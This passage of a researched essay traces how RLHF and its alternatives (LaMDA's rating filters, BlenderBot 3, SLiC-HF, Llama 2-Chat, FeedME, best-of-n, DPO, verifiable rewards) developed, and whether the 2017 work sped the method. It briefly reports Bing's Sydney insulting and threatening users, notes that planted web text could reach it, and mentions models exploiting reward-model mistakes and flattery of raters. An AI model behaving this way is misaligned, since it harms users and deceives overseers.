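where k is a constant for a given model. To double the gain, the policy has to reach four times the divergence. They explained this with a small change of size d to the policy. The reward changes in proportion to d, but the divergence grows with d², because it is at its minimum of zero when the two models are identical. The pattern suggests that most of the training stays close to the original model. They wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills at all in this range or mainly picks out behavior that the model was already capable of. If it mainly picks out existing behavior, a weak model has little for it to find.

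"The whole reason" is still an exaggeration. GPT grew out of Alec Radford's research on predicting text. Chris Olah, another founder, added in the same conversation that OpenAI's safety team had studied scaling partly to forecast AI progress, so that others would take the team and its concerns seriously. Amodei agreed. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a model it could sell.

If his account is even partly true, the safety researchers contributed both a training method and some of the push toward models strong enough to benefit from it, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without them. Other organizations did build such models. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei mentioned DeepMind, Google, and groups in China, South Korea and Israel, and joked that everyone seemed to have one. But most of those models came after GPT-3, and at least some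 of their developers were responding to it, so we can't tell from them how long the others would have taken on their own.

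## Google and Meta, which had no part in the 2017 paper

Google and Meta (called Facebook until 2021) are a better test than Anthropic or DeepMind of whether a large company would have reached the method on its own. Anthropic's founders had already used human feedback at OpenAI, and DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper. Google and Meta both had strong language models, money to pay annotators and years of experience with chatbots.

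In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that, leaving Anthropic aside, no other lab that focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. The published record supports his claim for Meta and for Google outside DeepMind. But by August 2022 both companies were training chatbots on human judgements, though not with full RLHF.

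Google had some ties to the 2017 paper. It has owned DeepMind since 2014, although the two kept separate research organizations until April 2023. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the paper, and Jaques had both worked at Google Brain, so anyone at Google curious about the method could have found somebody to ask.

### LaMDA

In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues reported in *LaMDA* that larger versions of Google's chatbot LaMDA held better conversations but were hardly any safer. In a test with provocative conversations, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters gave safe replies 84.8% of the time, and the largest, with 137 billion, did so 88.0% of the time. The team turned to human ratings to make the replies safer.

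Crowdworkers talked to LaMDA, and other crowdworkers rated its replies. For quality, five people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness alone is too easy a standard, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. For safety, some workers chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics and some tried to provoke the model. Three people then checked each reply against a list of rules based on Google's published AI principles.

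The quality ratings covered 6,400 conversations, for which the paper gives two different turn counts, 121,000 and 61,000. The safety ratings covered 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. In another 4,000 conversations, workers looked up LaMDA's factual claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to imitate these searches and corrections.

The researchers trained LaMDA itself to predict the ratings. The training text contained a conversation and a reply, followed by the name of a quality, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and a 1 or a 0. To score a new reply, they used the probability LaMDA gave to the number they wanted. This took little extra computation because LaMDA had already processed the conversation and the reply while writing it.

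They used the predictions in two ways. In conversation, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and showed the user the one with the highest

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

LaMDA scores a reply by tripling its estimated chance of being sensible, then adding its chances of being specific and interesting. If those chances are 95%, 10% and 5% for "I don't know", it scores 2.85 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 3.00. A livelier reply with chances of 85%, 80% and 40% scores 2.55 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 3.75 and ranks higher. An interesting reply that makes little sense, with chances of 30%, 90% and 80%, scores only 2.60.

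The researchers also used the predictions to filter training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like them.

LaMDA thus had a learned model of human judgement but no reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning it learned to imitate existing dialogue that the predictor had scored highly, and it never trained on scores for its own replies. This limits how much it can improve, but also how much it can exploit the predictor's mistakes.

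| Training of the largest model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Factual replies that sources support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| Quality and safety ratings | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| The same, plus learning to look things up | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

The gains are large for so little data. They combine the effects of ranking replies and of the filtered dialogue, so it is unclear how much the model's own writing improved. With all the fine-tuning, even the 2-billion-parameter model beat the pretrained 137-billion-parameter model on the first four measures. OpenAI reported a similar result for InstructGPT two months later.

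Thoppilan and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper or OpenAI's two summarization papers. They do cite WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions from web pages and was trained partly on human comparisons, but they describe it as learning to imitate people. They also cite a DeepMind paper on the alignment of language agents that Irving co-wrote. So they knew some related work, but Meena, a chatbot that Google published in 2020, is a more obvious source for LaMDA's design. Meena's developers had asked people whether its replies were sensible and specific, and Meena chose among several candidate replies using their probability and length. Training a model to predict the ratings, and choosing by those predictions instead, was a natural next step, probably not influenced by the 2017 paper.

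### Feedback from users at Meta

Since Facebook's dialogue experiments of 2016, Jason Weston's group at Meta had wanted chatbots to learn from the people who use them. In August 2022 the group put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paying crowdworkers for feedback does not scale and may miss what ordinary users care about. Visitors could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologized and sometimes asked what it should have done better.

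Trolls can make feedback from the public unreliable. In one of the group's tests, a model trained on feedback had an error rate of 4% when all users were helpful and 31% when half were trolls. Removing suspicious users and examples lowered the 31% to 12%. The group planned to filter feedback this way in later versions.

The version that Meta released had learned from paid workers in a companion study, but not yet from its visitors. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, had 152 people propose 1,108 tasks, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then asked smaller chatbots for help with these tasks in more than 14,000 conversations. They marked whether each reply was good. If it was not, they explained what was wrong, identified the step that had failed (the web search, the use of the results or the wording of the reply)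 and supplied a correction. The conversation then continued as if the chatbot had got that step right.

The simplest way the researchers used this feedback was to train the chatbot to imitate the corrections. They also trained a small reward model on the good-or-bad marks and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies, either while the chatbot was in use or in advance, as examples for the chatbot to imitate. They called the second use reward-based learning. A fourth method, DIRECTOR, gave the language model a second output, so that it estimated both how likely each possible next word was and whether the word belonged in a reply that people would like. It combined the two estimates to choose the word.

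The table shows how workers judged BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot with about 3 billion parameters, after each kind of training.

| Training on feedback | Good replies | Average final rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Reward model picks the reply in use | 36.1% | 3.00 |
| Reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 3.22 |
| DIRECTOR, good-or-bad marks | 37.8% | 3.07 |
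| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 |
| Corrections to every step | 42.0% | 3.35 |
| DIRECTOR, marks and corrections to every step | 47.0% | 3.38 |

Corrections helped this chatbot more than good-or-bad marks, which is unsurprising, since a correction gives the model a better answer to copy. Reward-based learning, the closest of these methods to RLHF, did poorly. It slightly increased the share of good replies but lowered the final rating, and the researchers did not test it with people on SeeKeR, their stronger chatbot. This was not a very fair test of the idea, because the reward model had only 311 million parameters and the first round of training data had fewer than 40,000 marked chatbot replies.

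The released version of BlenderBot 3 had learned by imitating people's corrections to every step, and did not yet use DIRECTOR. Workers rated 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, the language model it started from, when OPT-175B was given a few examples. The developers relied on a separate classifier to block unsafe replies.

By then the group knew about RLHF. Xu and colleagues cite both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, though not the 2017 paper. They cite them as examples of web interfaces that collect rankings, and don't discuss the reinforcement learning. Weston's group had been training chatbots on feedback since before the 2017 paper, and would almost certainly have continued without it. But there is little sign that the group was heading toward RLHF. It wanted users to explain what had gone wrong, and comparisons would not have captured those explanations.

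### Google's ranking method

Google published a close variant of RLHF in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn from human comparisons without PPO, which they found complicated to run. PPO usually needs memory for a reward model and another network that estimates future reward, and it has to generate new text throughout training.

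The group already had a method called Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which some of the same researchers had published in the autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. It trained a model to give higher probability to texts that resembled a human-written reference. The new paper replaced that resemblance with human preference. For a document x, a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected summary y⁻, the loss is

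max(0, δ − ln P(y⁺|x) + ln P(y⁻|x)) − λ ln P(y_ref|x)

The first part depends on how much more probable the model makes the preferred summary than the other. With δ = 1, this part is 1 when the two summaries are equally probable, about 0.3 when the preferred one is twice as probable, and zero when it is about 2.7 times as probable. Beyond that it stays at zero, so it no longer trains the model to widen the gap. The second part, weighted by λ, rewards the model for keeping a reference summary y_ref probable. It serves the same purpose as a KL penalty without requiring a second copy of the model in memory.

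Zhao and colleagues used comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's group at OpenAI had released. In the simplest version, they trained directly on these pairs, with no reward model, but the summaries kept getting longer during training. In a more stable version, they generated eight new summaries of each post, and a separate 11-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAI's data compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

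Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time, although Google's summarizer had only 770 million parameters. But Google's summaries were about 12% longer, and the two systems did about equally well on summaries of similar length. This is good evidence that the method, with the help of a large ranking model, can match PPO on one task.

*SLiC-HF* combines OpenAI's data and results with work that Google had already started. Google's summarization researchers had a way to train on texts ranked by their resemblance to a reference. *SLiC-HF* used human judgement instead, the same step that Böhm's group in Darmstadt had taken in 2019. But by 2023 the Google researchers were looking for a less computationally demanding way to do what OpenAI had shown to be worthwhile. Some of them also belonged to Google DeepMind, which Google had formed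 the month before the paper appeared by merging its AI research groups.

The first use of RLHF in Google's products is harder to date. In July 2023, Meta's researchers wrote that Bard, the chatbot Google had released that March, was heavily fine-tuned to human preferences, as were ChatGPT and Claude. They were describing a competitor's system and did not name the algorithm Google used.

### Llama 2

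Meta's adoption is much better documented. The company released its language model LLaMA, trained without RLHF, in February 2023, and Llama 2 that July. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) names RLHF as a notable difference between them, though Meta used it only for the chat version, Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the training in detail.

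Meta's team began with supervised fine-tuning and collected 27,540 written answers. It checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so it moved more of its effort to comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two answers and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The team collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released.

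Touvron and colleagues added the strength of the preference to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m))))

Here m is a margin that is larger for stronger preferences. If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the loss with no margin is 0.31. If the annotator found the chosen answer significantly better and m is 1, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

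Like Anthropic, the team found that helpfulness and safety conflict, and it trained a reward model for each. It used the safety score when the prompt looked risky or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

The team produced five successive versions of the chat model. For the first four, it had the largest model write several answers to each prompt and then trained it to imitate the one with the highest reward. This was essentially the reward-based learning that had done badly at Meta a year earlier, but with far more data and with reward models built from the chat model itself. One side effect was that the third version got worse at writing rhymes, which the team fixed by adding the best answers from earlier versions to the training data. The team added PPO with a KL penalty only for the fifth version. In the final tests, people preferred the largest model's answers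 to ChatGPT's in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie.

Llama 2-Chat mostly adopted published work. Touvron and colleagues cite the 2017 paper and credit Stiennon's group with first showing the method on text. They took their basic loss from InstructGPT and their PPO setup from Stiennon's paper, and they trained their first reward models on public data that included Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons. No one from Xu's six-author study worked on the Llama 2 paper, and only four of BlenderBot 3's eighteen authors did. For training on the best of several answers, the team cited not only Anthropic but also earlier work by Thomas Scialom, one of its leaders.

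Both companies may have started on these methods some time before they published them, so the dates of the papers show only the latest they could have started. But Touvron and colleagues recall that many of Meta's researchers preferred supervised annotation at the start of the project, because a written answer contains more information than a choice between answers. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. They changed their minds when it proved highly effective for its cost. They had these doubts even though they were experts with ample computing power, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already published detailed instructions. Without those examples, Meta would probably have been slow to try reinforcement learning, however much feedback its chatbots collected.

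## Whether simpler training would have done the same job

Companies that never tried reinforcement learning would still have wanted language models that did what users asked. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that they could have built them, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thought that if the industry had ended up without RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked well enough, rather than that nobody had tried it. Habryka replied that good training examples are hard to produce and give developers less control, such as over what a chatbot says about controversial subjects. If Christiano is right, the industry would have lost little by getting RLHF later.

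Developers had four main alternatives by 2023, and each leaves out different parts of RLHF.

| Method | Human judgements of outputs | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | No | No | No |
| Imitating top-rated answers (FeedME) | Ratings | No | Disputed |
| Picking the best of n answers | Usually comparisons | Yes | No |
| DPO | Comparisons | No | No |
| RLHF | Usually comparisons | Yes | Yes |

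### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many existing tasks, each rewritten as an instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets, such as translated sentences and labeled film reviews, and wrote ten templates for each. An English sentence paired with its French translation became a request to translate the sentence into French. They trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and excluded the type being tested from training.

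FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in the prompt. Training on the same data without the instructions worked much worse. But instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because learning about 40 tasks used up their capacity.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) described T0, a model trained in much the same way. Through an open call, 36 people in eight countries contributed prompts. T0 had only 11 billion parameters but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not trained on, so small models can benefit too, at least with a different design and more varied prompts. Sanh and colleagues called FLAN concurrent work, so instruction tuning looks like a fairly clear case of two groups making the same discovery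 independently, and neither needed anyone to judge a model's outputs.

OpenAI tested whether training on academic datasets was enough for its customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the full-sized GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN data and another on about a million from the T0 data. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that academic datasets favor tasks a program can grade, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

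However, most of this gap may not have come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's supervised model, trained to imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts, won about 70% of its comparisons with the FLAN version and 73% with the T0 version. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with that supervised model. By these figures, training on written answers to realistic prompts produced about as large an improvement as the rankings and reinforcement learning that followed. OpenAI did not test how much more the supervised model would have improved if the labelers had spent their ranking hours writing more answers.

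Instruction tuning held up better on the academic tests. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares FLAN with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN was slightly ahead on two of eight datasets and behind by 2.5 to 32 points on the other six, but text-davinci-003 was also a newer model with a different starting point.

### Imitating only the best answers

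While researching RLHF, OpenAI also sold models trained by a simpler method it called FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"). Labelers rated a model's answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained a model to imitate the answers rated 7, along with answers written by people.

Supervised training on only the top-rated answers is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. In the update that Kreutzer's group used for translation in 2017, an answer's probability changes in proportion to its score minus the average score. If answers with the top rating of 7 score 1, all others score 0, and the average is left out, that update is the same as the supervised training. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* therefore counted repeated rounds of this training as reinforcement learning. Another objected that if all sufficiently good answers are treated alike, the model never learns to do better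 than a typical one of them. The training also drops answers rated 1 and answers rated 6 alike, so the model learns about bad answers only indirectly.

FeedME came from the same company as InstructGPT, and very likely the same labeling operation, so it doesn't show that a company without experience of human feedback would have done the same. But filtering a model's outputs by rating is an obvious idea, and Google filtered dialogue in a similar way for LaMDA.

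Two models that OpenAI offered in 2022 allow a comparison between simpler training and PPO. Text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME, the simpler method, while text-davinci-003, released on November 28, two days before ChatGPT, was trained with PPO on a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest.

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 Yelp reviews, with four examples in the prompt | 91.6% | 87.2% |
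| Length of a summary meant to be one sentence | 23 words | 42 words |
| Overall quality of made-to-order summaries, from 1 to 5 | 2.34 | 3.24 |
| Including the important information, from 1 to 5 | 2.60 | 3.70 |
| Leaving out irrelevant information, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.71 |
| Summaries without factual errors | 64% | 71% |

The first two rows come from Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published soon after the release. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it was hardly neutral, but it reported losses as well as gains. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, on the same reviews. It could also write rhyming poems when asked, which the older model mostly could not.

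The other rows come from *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023). They wrote 100 specific requests about BBC articles, such as a timeline of one man's experiences in the 1970s, and had people rank five summaries for each. A summary's score is 5 minus the number of summaries ranked above it, so a score of 3.24 means that fewer than two of the other four ranked higher on average. The gain from 2.34 is substantial, but some of it may come from length. Scale found that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more than the older model on the same prompts. In the rankings, the newer model gained most on including important information, which people also cared about more than conciseness. Supervised training on longer examples can also produce longer answers.

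The extra training did little to improve results on tests with a right answer. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested several OpenAI models on 21 language-understanding datasets. Text-davinci-003, which had that training, did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse at judging sentiment and deciding whether two sentences mean the same. (Elsewhere, the paper lists the second of these among text-davinci-003's best tasks when the prompt contains no examples.) The paper concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's but adds little knowledge.

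None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available to train each model, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different algorithm. It may also have gone through FeedME training before PPO. Some of the answers that text-davinci-002 imitated may have come from models already trained with RLHF, in which case the comparison understates what RLHF contributed.

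For typical answers, the evidence fits Christiano's view reasonably well. One commenter who had used the models on most working days for a year wrote that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002, and that the further improvement with text-davinci-003 was much less clear. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT better from the first day. But ChatGPT had also been trained specifically for conversation, and Christiano expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

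### Picking the best of several answers

A developer with a reward model can skip reinforcement learning and instead generate several answers, then show the user the one that scores highest. If the language model writes a good answer 30% of the time, the chance of getting at least one good answer in 4 independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With 16 attempts, it is over 99%. The real gain is smaller because the reward model will not always recognize the good answer.

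This selection also keeps the answers close to what the original model would write. The KL divergence from that model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. The divergence in Anthropic's RLHF could go far higher, though it usually stayed below 100. A small divergence leaves less room to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it also limits how much the behavior can change. If the model would give a certain kind of answer only once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost never produce it.

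DeepMind found with GopherCite that selecting among answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. OpenAI had a similar result with WebGPT in December 2021. The best version of WebGPT was trained to imitate people's searches and answers, without reinforcement learning, and a reward model then chose among 64 attempts.

The drawback is that writing 64 answers takes about 64 times as much computation as writing one, which is tolerable in a study but not for a free chatbot with millions of users. A developer can limit the extra computation to training by having the model imitate the selected answers, as Meta did for the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat.

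Picking the best of n responses is a good substitute for PPO, but it still needs a reward model fitted to human judgements, which was the 2017 paper's main idea. Anyone who had developed this method would therefore already have had most of RLHF.

### Bad answers and Bing's "Sydney"

Much of the dispute about *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was over whether to judge a model by its best answers or its worst. One commenter guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. If a chatbot says something scandalous in one conversation out of 10,000, its average rating hardly changes, but with a million conversations a day, that happens 100 times daily. Another commenter cared only about the best of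 five answers and could ignore the rest, but a large company can't do that with a public chatbot.

A plausible mechanism supports this guess. A model that imitates good dialogues trains mostly on conversations that went well. Once it writes something odd, it is continuing a conversation unlike its training examples, and its next reply may be odder still. In RLHF, the model writes its own replies during training, and the bad ones lower its reward.

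Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users and declared its love to others, mostly in long conversations. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Habryka argued that Sydney was what the next best method after RLHF produced, and that it was not a viable product. People had tried just as hard to provoke ChatGPT, with much less disastrous results.

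This argument relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft, in its hurry, had given an unfinished version of GPT-4 only supervised training. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4, but did not publish enough detail about its training to settle the question. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training. This fits the guess, but the newspaper did not specify what kind of training was missing.

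Even if Branwen was right, Sydney may only show that Microsoft did the supervised training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither of those two had been trained with RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but remained skeptical, and said he would bet that Microsoft could not fix the problem with supervised training alone. Sydney also read search results, so users could plant text on the web for it to find. No earlier comparison of training methods had included that.

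Sydney is better evidence about the effects of a rushed release than about the choice of training algorithm. Results from the labs also suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent bad answers by itself. InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to, because its labelers had put helpfulness first, and Sparrow broke more rules when DeepMind trained it on the preference score alone. Both results depended on what the labelers were asked to judge. RLHF probably has an advantage here, since it can penalize a specific kind of reply without anyone writing a better one, but nobody seems to have measured that advantage in 2022 or 2023 while holding the data and the model constant.

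### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model because the policy itself can serve as one.

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, to maximize the reward minus the KL penalty. As in Jaques's work on melodies, the best possible policy for a reward r is

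π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse, to give the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = τ × ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the difference is

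d = τ × ln(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − τ × ln(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

and the loss is the usual one for a reward model:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d)))

The loss in direct preference optimization uses only the probabilities that the policy and the frozen reference model assign to existing answers. The developer can therefore train on a fixed file of comparisons, as in supervised fine-tuning, without having the policy generate answers during training.

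At the start the policy and the reference model are the same, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose τ = 0.1, and training makes A twice as probable and B half as probable. Then d is 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. To give A a 73% chance of being preferred, the ratio of A's probability to B's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000. If A has 100 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 10% is enough.

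The loss depends only on how probable A is relative to B, which is also a weakness. If A becomes half as probable and B a quarter as probable, the loss falls as much as if A's probability had doubled and B's had stayed the same. The probability taken from A and B goes to other answers, which nobody has judged and which may be worse than both. In RLHF, the policy would generate some of those answers during training, and the reward model would score them.

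DPO is simpler than PPO, and Rafailov's group found it at least as good at summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. But it is doubtful as an independent substitute for RLHF, because the group derived it from the RLHF objective and tested it on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected for RLHF. The mathematics was available before the 2017 paper, in the Bradley–Terry formula and Jaques's expression for the best policy. Google's SLiC-HF, which also trained on pairs, appeared in the same month as DPO and extended a method from before ChatGPT. So somebody might well have developed training on pairs without starting from RLHF, but the people who developed it were trying to simplify a method they already knew was useful.

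### Comparisons since 2023

Researchers could soon test the alternatives much more cheaply than OpenAI had. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) replaced human annotators with simulated ones and compared eleven methods, including PPO and expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best answers. The methods ranked almost the same as with real human feedback, with a correlation of 0.98.

In 2024 two groups compared DPO with PPO. Hamish Ivison and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, found that PPO was better by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general use. Better preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Shusheng Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried and did especially well on hard programming problems. They also showed that DPO can favor answers outside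 its training data, the weakness described above. The difference is small for a chatbot, so many developers reasonably chose the easier method. It matters more for code and mathematics, where one mistake can ruin an answer.

A more recent result suggests that the training algorithm can help even without preferences. *RLSR* (2025) rewards a model for answers that are close in meaning to the written answers used in supervised fine-tuning. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better this way than with ordinary imitation on 12 of 18 tests with one dataset and on 16 with another. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did better on 13 tests with one dataset but only 9 with the other, though these counts rose to 15 and 12 when a stronger model measured the similarity. The counts do not show how large the gains were. But if the result holds, reinforcement learning can get more out of good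 examples than imitation does, which is consistent with Christiano's "nearly as well."

### Rewards that a program can check

Since late 2024 the largest change has been a move toward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which need no human judgement. A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. It can do this millions of times, whereas human raters get tired and can be swayed by flattery.

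The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its model R1. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Imitation could hardly have produced this improvement, since nobody had written out solutions in the long, self-correcting style that the model developed.

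DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers to a question are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Apart from dividing by the standard deviation, this update is closer to the one Kreutzer's group used for translation in 2017 than to anything in that year's safety paper.

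The best-documented recipes now combine several of these methods. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, published in November 2024, uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute's OLMo 3 models of November 2025 follow the same order. Many of OLMo 3's preference pairs involve no human choice, because they pair a large model's answer with a much smaller model's, on the assumption that the large model's is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers both preference rewards and rewards from automatic checkers as extensions of the same theory.

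These recipes give some support to both sides. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 use DPO where InstructGPT used PPO on a reward model, as Christiano would have expected of an easier method that worked about as well. But reinforcement learning has become more important, and by 2025 developers who had never used RLHF would have had a strong reason to adopt reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. An automatic checker still cannot determine whether a reply is kind, clear or safe to send. DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage of training R1.

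## How much sooner the 2017 work brought the method

By the end of 2022, developers could have made language models much more helpful without RLHF, and by 2025 they had a separate reason to use reinforcement learning. Some form of the method was very likely to come eventually. The dispute is about when it would have come without the 2017 work and how much the delay matters.

The most detailed debate about how much sooner the 2017 work brought the method began in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano was answering people in AI safety who thought his research had sped up a dangerous technology. Habryka agreed with them and made the most detailed case for their view.

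### Whether somebody else would have built it

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team at OpenAI worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have done it once it did. He called it increasingly "overdetermined", meaning that so many people would have had reason to build it that removing any one of them would change little. He based this partly on conversations with people at OpenAI before his own project, after which he never thought it plausible that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models.

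These conversations are better evidence about reinforcement learning than about human feedback. Translation and summarization researchers were already using reinforcement learning on text in 2017, mostly with automatic scores as the reward. A lab could have trained models this way for years before paying people to compare answers.

Christiano also named John Schulman as a likely substitute for his own team. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had led the development of PPO, and Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. According to Christiano, Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3 rather than RLHF, and had similar taste in research. Christiano therefore thought Schulman would have built RLHF or "something else equally good".

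Schulman's account supports the point about GPT-3. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him, and that he changed his team's direction only after GPT-3. He gave practical reasons for building a chatbot. Pretrained models were hard to prompt, and he had learned from working on WebGPT that people want to ask follow-up questions. When GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, the team quickly noticed that it was good at helping with code.

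But by the time Schulman turned to language models, Christiano's team was finishing its second paper on human feedback. That work led to the instruction-following models, which Schulman called OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort in 2022. His team eventually combined the training data for those models with its own chat data. His account shows that he wanted a helpful assistant, but it can't show that he would have thought of fitting a reward model to comparisons if his colleagues hadn't already done it.

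Habryka replied that, apart from Anthropic, no other lab focused on making AI more capable had built an RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. The example of Schulman did not persuade him either, since Schulman also had safety motives. Habryka guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's later career fits both descriptions. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on alignment, then helped start another AI company, Thinking Machines.

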